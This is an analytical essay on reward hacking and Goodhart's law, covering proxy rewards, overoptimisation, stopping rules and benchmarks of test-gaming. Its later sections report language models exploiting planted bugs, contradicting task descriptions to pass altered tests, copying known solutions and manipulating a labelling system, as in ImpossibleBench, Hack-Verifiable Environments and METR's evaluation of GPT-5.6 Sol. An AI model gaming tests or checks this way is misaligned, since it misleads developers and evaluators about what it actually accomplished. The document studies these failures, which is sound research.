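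Skalse and colleagues go beyond their theorem when they write that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". They also acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". More modestly, they advise developers to use a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then check the policy itself before deploying it.

### Using the theorem to certify a proxy

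The theorem compares a proxy with a true reward that is already given. To certify that a proxy has no gaps, a designer would have to show that it ranks policies as the true reward does, or at least never reverses that ranking on a limited list of policies. Both require knowing how the true reward ranks the policies. A designer lacks this knowledge when the ultimate criterion arrives too late, has never been written down or is unsettled.

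A designer can certify that a proxy has no gaps if they know the true reward and want only to speed up learning. For example, an engineer who wants an agent to win a race can reward it for winning and add potential-based rewards for progress along the course. These additions provably leave the ranking of policies unchanged, so the engineer doesn't need to test any policies. The proxy is free of gaps only because it contains the true reward.

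Showing that a proxy has a gap takes much less knowledge. If the policy set contains an open set and some reward function expresses the designer's target, it is enough to find two policies that a non-trivial proxy scores equally but the designer values differently. The proxy is then not equivalent to the target, so by the theorem it ranks some other pair of policies in the wrong order, though that pair may be hard to find. For instance, a tutoring program's developer who cares about curiosity needs to find only two versions of the tutor that get the same ratings but differ in how curious they leave the pupils.

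A developer who is uncertain about the target cannot certify that a proxy is free of gaps on such a set. Suppose the developer knows that exam marks deserve either 40 or 60 per cent of the weight and curiosity the rest, but doesn't know which figure is right. If different versions of the tutor can trade marks for curiosity, the two targets rank some versions differently. A useful proxy that was unhackable for both targets would have to be equivalent to both, so the targets would have to be equivalent to each other, which they are not. Any useful proxy will therefore have a gap for at least one of them.

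The result is different if there is no right weight to discover. The mother who could not choose between two tutors considered a change worse only if it was worse at every weight between 40 and 60 per cent. A proxy that gives marks and curiosity equal weight has no exploitable gap by her standard, because any change she considers worse is also worse at 50 per cent and so cannot raise the proxy. An unsettled target can be easier to satisfy than a definite but unknown one, although the developer still has to measure marks and curiosity accurately and know which weights she would accept.

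All of this assumes that some reward function describes the target. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier work showing that some rankings of policies don't correspond to any reward function of the usual kind. Suppose the robot's owner wants it to be predictable. The owner would be equally happy if it always cleaned the attic or always cleaned the kitchen, but less happy if it picked one of them at random each day. The expected return of the random policy is an average of the other two, so no reward for cleaning rooms can rank it below both. Theorem 1 can't be applied to this owner's preferences, because there is no true reward to compare the proxy with.

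## How far an imperfect proxy can be optimised

Few designers can show that a proxy is free of gaps, but they may not need to. A proxy with gaps can still improve a system if training stops before the system exploits them. How far training can safely go depends largely on how the proxy's errors change at very high scores.

### Noise and glitches

In the simplest model, an answer's proxy score is its target value plus an independent error. Suppose a program writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so that a larger *n* means more optimisation pressure. If target value and error are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the result is regressional Goodhart. An answer that scores 4 has an expected target value of only 2, but increasing *n* still improves the chosen answer's target value on average.

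Suppose the scorer works like this for 999 answers in 1,000 but glitches on the other one. A glitch's error is typically about 100 times larger, and its distribution has heavy tails, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls slowly with their size. (These figures use Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, stretched a hundredfold.) The expected target value is still 2 at a score of 4 and 2.7 at a score of 6, but it drops to 0.04 at a score of 8. Ordinary answers almost never score 8, so nearly every answer that does is a glitch, and its score contains almost no information about its quality.

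| Answers to choose from | Average target value of the winner, normal errors | With rare glitches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | about 0 |

Scoring glitches have little effect when a designer picks the highest-scoring of 100 answers. With 10,000 answers, a glitch nearly always gives one of them a huge score, so the answer picked is no better than one chosen at random.

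Whenever the error has a heavy tail and the target a light one, the expected target value falls back to its average as the score rises without limit. It does not fall below average, because the error is independent of the target. Selection does worse than picking at random only when high scores come at the target's expense, as when an office assistant stops filing to chat with the supervisor.

### What the tails decide

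*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) and later work by Majka and El-Mhamdi examine such cases more generally. They measure how proxy and target correlate among candidates whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises the results. If the target has a heavier tail than the discrepancy between proxy and target, more selection keeps helping. As the discrepancy's tail gets heavier, the correlation shrinks towards zero and more selection becomes useless. In the worst regime, called strong Goodhart, the correlation turns negative and more selection lowers the target, in some cases without limit. The proofs cover particular families of distributions, so the rule about tails is a well-supported pattern but not a general theorem.

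Developers who train a language model on a learned reward usually penalise it for moving away from the model they started with, but this safeguard can fail if the reward's error is heavy-tailed. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to each answer. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, with heavy-tailed error, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with no gain on the target.

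Suppose, for example, that the chance of an error larger than *t* is 1/*t*³, so the original model produces an error above a million once in 10¹⁸ answers. If a new model produces such errors once in 100,000 answers but otherwise behaves like the original, the expected proxy reward rises by more than 10 points. The new model's KL divergence from the original is only about 0.0003 nats (units based on natural logarithms). If the error were normally distributed with a variance of 1, raising its average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

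When errors are light-tailed and independent, by contrast, Kwa and colleagues found that loosening the penalty makes the target rise without limit. They also searched several openly available reward models for extreme scores and found results consistent with light tails, but warned that other sources of reward might have heavy ones.

Maier and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that training never fully achieves the objective developers specify, and that this objective never fully expresses what developers want. Because nobody can write down the target, nobody can know the tail of the discrepancy between the proxy and the target. They therefore regard strong Goodhart as "a plausible default" for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation, and call for a principled limit on how far developers optimise such systems.

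Their premises support caution, but not this default. Ignorance of the tails does not make heavy ones likely, and the measurements by Kwa and colleagues are evidence against heavy tails in the reward models they tested. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues more convincingly that a proxy leaves out many dimensions of human preferences, and that the discrepancy can grow along any of them. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, but they also hold that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Without knowing that point, nobody can tell how large the margin is.

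### Over-optimised reward models

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how a target rises and then falls as a language model is optimised against a proxy for it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced them. Gao and colleagues used its choices between pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

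They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was to generate *n* answers and keep the one the proxy liked best. They measured pressure by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For the best of *n* answers, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is only 5.9 nats when *n* is 1,000. Two simple curves fitted the change in gold score:

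- best of *n*: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β ln *d*)

α describes the initial benefit of optimisation and β how quickly over-optimisation erodes it. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The second peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, choosing the best of *n* answers would work best when *n* was about 150. If the curve held that far, choosing from 24 million would be no better than taking the first answer.

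Larger proxy models and more training data reduced the decline. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning did not measurably improve the gold score the model reached at a given distance, so it had about the same effect as stopping earlier.

The experiment worked because the target was another reward model, which Gao and colleagues could run as often as they liked. Using a model as the target also limits what the experiment can show about people, since two reward models may share faults that human judges would notice. Gao and colleagues estimated the constants α and β from the gold scores, so a developer who has only the proxy cannot use the curves to find where the gold score peaks.

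The later theorem by Kwa and colleagues explains part of this pattern by showing that the KL penalty's weakness can be inherent, at least when errors are heavy-tailed. Other researchers tried combining several reward models so that their errors would partly cancel out. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

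*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why the true return can rise and then fall as a policy optimises a proxy. Like Skalse and colleagues' proof, it compares the directions in which the proxy return and the true return rise fastest as visit counts change. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, a policy that follows the proxy also raises the true return at first. But the environment limits which visit counts are possible. Once the policy reaches such a limit, it can keep raising the proxy return only by moving along the limit, which may lower the true return.

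The cleaning robot with a small battery shows both stages. Its proxy counts rooms, so cleaning the kitchen earns half as much proxy reward as cleaning the attic and bedroom, even though the kitchen is worth 3 and the other two rooms together are worth 2.5. Suppose the robot starts by cleaning the kitchen on 10 per cent of days, the attic and bedroom on another 10 per cent, and nothing on the rest. As it follows the proxy, it does both jobs more often, with attic and bedroom days increasing twice as fast as kitchen days, until it works every day. By then it cleans the kitchen on 37 per cent of days, and the true return has risen from 0.55 to 2.68. After that, it can gain proxy reward only by cleaning the kitchen less often. It eventually stops cleaning the kitchen, and the true return falls to 2.5.

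Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule from this picture. Let θ be the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the two directions. Training should stop when the proxy return gained per unit of change in the visit counts falls below sin θ times the rate at which the proxy would rise without limits. In the robot's case, θ is about 24 degrees and the rate without limits is 2.24, so the threshold is 0.90. The robot gains at the full rate until it works every day. The rate then drops to 0.71, so training stops at the best point on the robot's path.

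The rule depends on the designer's estimate of θ. A designer who wrongly believed the angle was at most 15 degrees would set the threshold at 0.58, and the robot would carry on and lose true reward. The rule can also be too cautious. If the kitchen were worth only 2 to the owner, carrying on would raise the true return from 2.32 to 2.5, but a designer who allowed for 24 degrees would still stop.

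Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 trials in small artificial environments. They created each proxy by mixing the true reward with a second, random reward, so this percentage is weak evidence of how often carefully designed proxies fail. With the correct angle, the stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

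### Staying close to a policy that works

The correlation between proxy and target in ordinary use is easier to estimate than an angle between them that covers every possible behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) starts from a reference policy the designer already has, such as a language model before reinforcement learning. It defines a proxy as *r*-correlated with the target if the two rewards have a correlation of *r* > 0 over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces.

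One proposal defines hacking as earning less true reward than the reference policy, and adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, χ², to prevent it. χ² is the average squared relative change in how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, weighted by how often the reference policy does so. It penalises large increases in rare behaviour much more heavily than the KL divergence does. The model that produced million-point errors once in 100,000 answers has a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats but a χ² of about 100 million.

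Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived a slightly tighter guarantee. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, the true reward equals *r* times the proxy plus √(1 − *r*²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Nothing is known about the remainder, so it might penalise exactly what the new policy does more often. If the new policy gains *g* on the proxy, its gain in true reward is at least

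*rg* − √(1 − *r*²) √(χ² − *g*²).

This is positive only if χ² is less than *g*²/(1 − *r*²). A policy that gains *g* must have a χ² of at least *g*², so the correlation *r* determines how far χ² can exceed that minimum. χ² can be up to 2.8 times the minimum with a correlation of 0.8, but only 1.19 times with a correlation of 0.4.

Laidlaw and colleagues' method, ORPO, maximises the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². Liu and colleagues instead use max-min optimisation, in which they look for the policy with the highest worst-case reward across all reward functions with the given correlation. They compared the two methods in five simulated tasks. In the language-model task, a model with 70 million parameters provided the proxy reward and one with 8 billion provided the true reward. The table gives results in standard deviations, with the reference policy at zero.

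| Task | ORPO: true reward | ORPO: worst case | Max-min: true reward | Max-min: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.91 | −19,600 | 12.70 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.04 | −5,310,000 | 1.25 | −63 |
| Blood glucose control | 6,000 | −27.54 | 6,300 | −1.71 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.28 | −1.51 | 4.56 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 8.30 | −1.84 | 5.38 | −0.10 |

Max-min optimisation improved the worst case in every task, but in three of them it earned less true reward than ORPO. In the pandemic task, ORPO did worse than the reference policy, so it failed by the definition it was designed around. Every worst case was below zero. The max-min policies beat the reference policy under the true reward, but the correlation alone could not have guaranteed this.

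A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. When Liu and colleagues used the proxy's features, the worst cases were positive, at 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. But the true rewards in these tasks include features that the proxies omit, such as commuting time. With the true reward's features, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

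Another weakness is that the guarantee holds only if the chosen value of *r* matches the actual correlation between the proxy and the target. Liu and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose *r*, so they tried several values for each task and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return. The traffic policy in the table assumes a correlation of 0.3. If the correlation were really 0.1, the policy's worst case would be about −2,800 instead of −268. The reported worst cases also leave out situations that the reference policy never visits, because a correlation measured under that policy provides no information about them.

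### How much a designer would have to specify

The methods discussed so far limit optimisation. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask what it would take to do without these limits. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, and an agent that knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *V* that lies between two baselines. The higher baseline is an untrained robot that moves its joints at random. It will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The lower baseline is a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward, which might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

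Their main theorem gives a minimum for the number of bits of information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain. Let ε be the average true reward from optimising an arbitrary reward, plus half a standard deviation. Let *p* be the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taking the outcome for which this chance is highest. The proxy must then contain at least *D*/*p* bits, where

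*D* = *V* log₂(*V*/ε) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − ε)).

*D* reflects how hard it is to identify one safe outcome. Dividing by *p* is necessary because the designer does not know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If the agent can reach only one in a million, the designer has to identify about a million safe outcomes to expect one that the agent can reach.

If *V* is 0.5, ε is 0.001 and *p* is one in a million, then *D* is about 4 and the proxy must contain about 4 million bits, which would fit into half a megabyte. But a person's choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so a designer who relied on such choices would need at least 4 million of them, which is a large number but not an impossible one.

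Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far larger, because describing a single outcome, such as the full record of a coding agent's future work, might take terabytes. But *D* measures how rare safe outcomes are, not the length of their descriptions. With *V* at 0.5, *D* reaches a terabyte only if ε has nearly 5 trillion zeros after the decimal point. Safe outcomes might be that rare among all possible records, since almost all of those are meaningless noise. A designer could rule out noise with a short instruction, however. The theorem does not allow for this because it assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a blackout on Monday is bad would reveal nothing about a blackout on Tuesday.

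A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, but rewards are still independent between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps if an agent that can reach one outcome in a group can always reach the others. It helps much more if attainability varies within groups. If each group contains 1,000 outcomes, and the agent can reach each of them independently with a chance of one in a million, it can reach at least one with a chance of about one in 1,000. The requirement then falls from 4 million bits to about 4,000. The real situation is probably between these two cases, and Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work.

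Two other assumptions favour Marklund and colleagues' conclusion. The first is that the true reward is independent of what the agent can achieve. But the world people live in shapes their wishes, so an agent that learned about that world would also learn something about those wishes. The second is that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns anything about the environment. Marklund and colleagues expect that an agent could do better if it kept asking people what they wanted.

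According to the abstract, the results apply to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines", but the conclusion qualifies this. Developers usually stop training early and then freeze the parameters, so deployed systems are not explicitly maximising an outcome-based reward. The theorem is best read as a warning about a perfect optimiser with a fixed goal, and its numbers depend on how well preferences generalise.

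Their last theorem shows that limited optimisation can make even a very crude proxy useful. It applies to agents that weigh proxy reward against KL divergence from the best policies available without any information. If some of those policies may really be better than others, even a slight hint can tilt the agent towards the better ones. So however few bits a designer can provide, there is some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than those policies. The theorem does not provide a way to find that proxy or level, and the improvement may be tiny.

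### Finding out what the guarantees assume

Each of these methods requires some knowledge of the target. A designer can estimate the correlation *r* by asking experts to judge a sample of the reference policy's outputs. With 400 outputs and a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would normally be about 0.02. But the experts' verdicts are themselves a proxy, and a sample can give a badly wrong estimate if errors have heavy tails. In the example with rare glitches, the correlation between proxy and target is 0.18. But two-thirds of samples of 400 would contain no glitch, and the designer would then estimate a correlation of about 0.71.

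The angle θ is harder to estimate because it depends on behaviour that the reference policy never shows. Karwowski and colleagues suggest inferring a bound from how the proxy was learned and how much data was used, or from expensive checks such as expert judgement. The tail of the error is even harder to estimate because it involves outputs that are rare until someone selects for them. Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores, which reveals the tail of the proxy but not how much of each high score is error.

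A designer can avoid estimating these quantities by checking the target as the pressure rises, a version of the cautious procedure that Neth considers. With rare glitches, experts who judged enough of the winning answers would find an average of 1.1 for the best of 10, 1.7 for the best of 100 and 1.4 for the best of 1,000. The designer could then go back to choosing from 100. But each check takes as long as observing the target, which for the tutoring program is ten years.

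## Games, proofs and software tests as criteria

Some targets can be checked without such a wait. A game of Go has a winner as soon as it ends, a proof checker can usually accept or reject a proof within minutes, and a developer can rerun software tests after every change to a program. If passing one of these checks is all the developer wants, the reward is an ultimate criterion.

Byrnes had such a case in mind when he told Cannell that a reward need not be a proxy. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its reward depended only on the result of each game, and Byrnes argued that winning was all DeepMind's programmers wanted from it. Cannell accepted that a game can supply a perfect reward but thought the case hardly interesting. He replied that people had built the environment and its reward, often as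 a proxy for some human concept. The tasks that matter for general AI, robots or self-driving cars are open-ended, and much of their difficulty lies in designing the reward.

Byrnes is right about the definition, since one exception refutes Cannell's claim that every reward function is a proxy. It makes no difference that people invented Go, because the result is the whole target for a player who only wants to win. But Cannell's reply raises a fair question about how many useful tasks resemble Go. The answer depends on how much of the target the check misses. A record of who won a game misses very little. A proof checker does not verify that a theorem is the one its reader had in mind, and software tests examine only part of what a program does. A learned judge only predicts what a person would say.

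### Winning under fixed rules

Even winning needs an exact definition. In chess, AlphaZero's reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A program that draws every game averages 0, and one that wins 40 per cent of its games and loses the rest averages −0.2. A player who must win the last game of a tournament would prefer the second program, so for that player AlphaZero's reward is a proxy with an exploitable gap. The rules of Go usually prevent draws by giving White an extra half point.

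If winning is all that anyone wants, a strange way of winning is a discovery rather than a fault. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the researchers who worked on them. In one, AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In the second game, AlphaGo used a type of move on the fifth line of the board, though players learn to use it only on the third or fourth. Some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game, and professionals now consider the move reasonable. In another case, an agent in a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations that made it appear to have succeeded. Dharna and colleagues attribute both kinds of surprise to the same process of optimisation. They chose the cases for being surprising, so the collection cannot show how common either kind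 is.

AlphaZero could choose only legal moves, and simple code determined the winner. A language model that plays a game through ordinary computer tools can do much more than make legal moves. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested 12 language models on 21 text-based games, including Wordle, Battleship and the Tower of Hanoi. The models could use a simulated file system where the researchers had planted shortcuts, such as a file containing the solution or a bug in the game's code. A program recorded every use of a shortcut, so nobody had to judge from a transcript whether a model had cheated.

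Each model played five runs of three games in each environment. The models used shortcuts in 17.2 per cent of runs, averaged over four types of shortcut, from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. They exploited planted bugs in 34.8 per cent of runs but tampered with an opponent's instructions in only 3.8 per cent. In smaller experiments with five models, shortcuts generally became more common as the games became harder, and explicitly banning them made them less common but did not eliminate them. Three models also played series of ten Wordle games, and a model that had used the shortcut once almost always used it again.

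These figures measure the use of shortcuts, which is not quite the same as cheating. The instructions for the main comparison did not forbid opening other files, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might do so out of curiosity. A weak player might also trigger a bug by accident. The Tower of Hanoi bug, for example, let players place a large disk on a smaller one, which a careless player might try anyway. But winning that way does not solve the puzzle, whatever the player intended. The software's report that the puzzle is solved is therefore a proxy, whereas solving it under the rules can be an ultimate criterion.

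### Proofs of the wrong theorem

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If the axioms are consistent and the kernel has no bugs, any proof it accepts establishes the formal statement, however odd the proof looks and whoever wrote it. For someone who wants to know whether that exact statement is true, an accepted proof is therefore the goal itself rather than a proxy for it.

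Mathematicians usually begin with a question in ordinary language, however, and someone has to translate it into Lean. For example, nobody has proved that every sufficiently large number *n* has a prime *p* above it, at most √*n* away. Suppose the translator writes the distance as *n* − *p* instead of *p* − *n*. Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero, so 5 − 7 is 0. Since *p* is larger than *n*, the distance is always 0, and every prime above *n* meets the condition. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is then enough to prove the formal statement. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the original question would still be open.

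A mistranslation can also make a true statement false. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. If the translator omits the word "positive", 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample. A system rewarded for either proving or refuting each statement could immediately earn the reward by giving this counterexample.

The harm depends on who writes the formal statements. If experts supply a fixed list with a few mistakes in it, a prover gains a few undeserved points. The gap is much wider if the system translates the problems itself and earns a reward for every proof. For example, a system might translate 100 problems faithfully and prove 40 of them. If it instead turned 50 of the problems into trivial statements, including 10 that it could have proved properly, it would have 80 proofs, but only 30 would answer the original questions.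 Catching such mistakes takes human judgement, but because software checks the proofs, a mathematician only has to read the statements and the definitions they use, which are usually much shorter.

Engineers can also prove that a program meets a formal specification for every possible input. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. Also requiring the output to contain exactly the same items as the input fixes this. Few targets outside mathematics and computing are so easy to write down, and nobody has a comparable specification for a good tutor.

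A developer can also choose the wrong quantity for a sound checker to count. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter language model to write Lean proofs, using five different reward signals and three training runs for each. When the only signal was a penalty for steps that Lean rejected, the model ended up proving almost nothing in all three runs. To see why, suppose each mistake loses one point. A model that makes 20 mistakes while proving three theorems scores −20, and one that never attempts a proof scores 0, even though Lean counts every mistake correctly.

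Three signals without penalties gave results well above zero in every run. The first rewarded any valid step, the second rewarded reducing what remained to be proved, and the third did the same as the second, but only if the model eventually completed the proof. Li and Shi describe the third signal as impossible to game, and it was the most consistent of the five. But the first signal also worked, even though a model can easily game it by adding valid steps that lead nowhere. The experiment therefore supports the warning about penalties better than it supports the idea that training succeeds when the reward can't be gamed.

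The remaining signal, which combined the penalty with a credit, failed in two runs and led to perfect success in the third, so three runs can establish little. The two authors, one of whom works for Pine AI, which sells AI agents, report that a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under their direction. They also report that an impressive speed-up in one early run turned into a slowdown when they repeated it.

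### Software that passes its tests

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose a developer wants a program that tells whether a whole number *n* is prime, and tests it on 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 9, 15 and 97. One candidate uses trial division, which looks for smaller numbers that divide *n*, but it wrongly calls 1 a prime. Another calls *n* prime if *n* is greater than 1 and divides 2ⁿ − 2. Every prime meets this condition, but so do some other numbers, the smallest of which is 341 (11 × 31). The third candidate is a lookup table that stores the correct answers for the eight test numbers and answers "not prime" for everything else.

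| Program | Tests passed | Correct answers for 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial division | 7 of 8 | 999 |
| Power rule | 8 of 8 | 997 |
| Lookup table | 8 of 8 | 836 |

The power rule passes every test but gives the wrong answer for three numbers up to 1,000. A programmer could adopt it in good faith, because a hundred tests chosen at random from that range would miss all three failures about 73 per cent of the time. The lookup table misses 164 of the 168 primes in the range, yet it scores as highly on the tests as the power rule and higher than trial division. The tests therefore have an exploitable gap, since replacing trial division with the lookup table raises the test score while lowering the number of correct answers.

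Wang and colleagues argue that any simplified score rates many different outputs as equal, and that training tends to find the ones easiest to produce. If a model can see the tests, for example, a lookup table of the expected answers is easier to produce than an algorithm.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often language models pass tests without doing the task as described. They altered the tests in two collections of coding tasks to contradict the written descriptions. In their simplest example, the description specifies a program that recognises primes, but a test requires the program to classify 7 as not prime. A model can pass only by violating the description or interfering with the tests. In the main experiments, they instructed the models to stop and report faulty tests, so the ideal pass rate was zero.

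One collection contained 103 short algorithmic problems, and the other contained 349 tasks from real software projects. When the researchers changed a single expected answer, GPT-5 passed 2.9 per cent of the algorithmic problems and 76 per cent of the real-project tasks. When they added a test that contradicted an existing one, GPT-5 passed 54 per cent of the real-project tasks. More capable models generally passed more often, although newer Claude models passed less often than an older one.

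Zhong and colleagues call the pass rate a "noiseless proxy" for a model's propensity to cheat, but their own results show that it depends heavily on the instructions. On the algorithmic problems with contradictory tests, changing the instructions reduced GPT-5's pass rate from 92 per cent to 1 per cent. The loosest instructions told the model both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so a model that passed may not have been cheating. Yet GPT-5's rate stayed above 85 per cent when the instructions no longer mentioned passing the tests, so the conflict in the instructions explains little of the behaviour.

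Letting models refer tasks from real projects to a human cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49 to 12 per cent, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the models then did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks.

On ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on tasks whose original versions were easy, whereas Roth and colleagues found more shortcuts in harder games. These results are compatible. Honest play is less likely to succeed in a harder game, so a shortcut is more useful. Honest work never passes on ImpossibleBench, so an easier task can only help a model find another way to pass.

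Both experiments show that models can readily produce the behaviour that a test-based reward would reinforce. They do not measure what such a reward teaches a model, because they tested models that developers had already trained.

### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also fail a program that fully meets the task description. SWE-bench Verified, from which Zhong and colleagues took their real-project tasks, contains 500 tasks that engineers had already screened for faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4 per cent).

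In 35.5 per cent of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One test, for example, loaded a function by a particular name, so a correct solution failed if it named the function differently. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered features that the description had left out, as when a description reported one bug and the tests checked for three. OpenAI had selected tasks that o3 often failed, so its review was more likely to reveal tests that reject correct work than tests that accept wrong work.

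OpenAI then recommended a newer collection, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the collection's 731 public tasks are broken. The audit also looked for tests that let incomplete solutions pass. For 9.4 per cent of all tasks, or about 69, human reviewers most often named this as the main fault, but a review by AI agents under human supervision did so for only 4.1 per cent, or about 30. Such faults may be harder to spot than tests that reject correct programs, because a wrong program that passes does not draw attention to the test.

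The two faults affect a reward differently. If the tests for a single task sometimes reject correct programs but never accept wrong ones, every program that passes is correct, so replacing a failing program with a passing one cannot make the work worse. Such a reward may slow learning, but it has no exploitable gap for that task.

A gap can still open when an agent has to divide its effort between tasks. An agent might always solve one task correctly but have its solution rejected by the tests, and solve another task half the time. On average, its total score is 0.5 and it produces 1.5 correct solutions. If it gives up on the first task and always solves the second, its total score rises to 1 but the number of correct solutions falls to 1.

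Tests with hidden requirements also reward a model for having seen the answers. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning included a detail from the release notes of a later version of the software. Every model OpenAI probed could reproduce the original solution or parts of the task text for some tasks. Passing such a task may be better evidence that the model saw the solution in training than that it can write software.

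The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. After auditing the benchmark, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied existing solutions instead of solving the tasks.

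### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026 a measure based on such checks, the time horizon, stopped giving a usable result when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

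METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model benefits from exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. It normally treats these attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

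The way an evaluator scores cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model honestly solves two of ten long tasks, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 40 per cent if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Only the last rate is above one half, so only the last puts tasks of that length within the model's time horizon. Each method rests on a different assumption about what the model would have done if it had not cheated, and the evaluator cannot tell from the test results which is right. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

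METR used its tasks to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, not to reward it during training. But a time horizon is informative only if passing a task shows that the model can do the work, and many of GPT-5.6 Sol's passes did not. METR had to rely on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

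### Learned judges

Tests cannot assess whether a program is easy to read or an explanation would help a beginner. A developer can train or instruct an AI model to judge such things, but its verdicts are a proxy for human judgement. Wang and colleagues point out that an AI judge passes on its blind spots and language preferences. The reward models that Gao and colleagues tested also became less reliable under heavy optimisation. Dharna and colleagues cite a case where language models manipulated a labelling system to make their performance look better.

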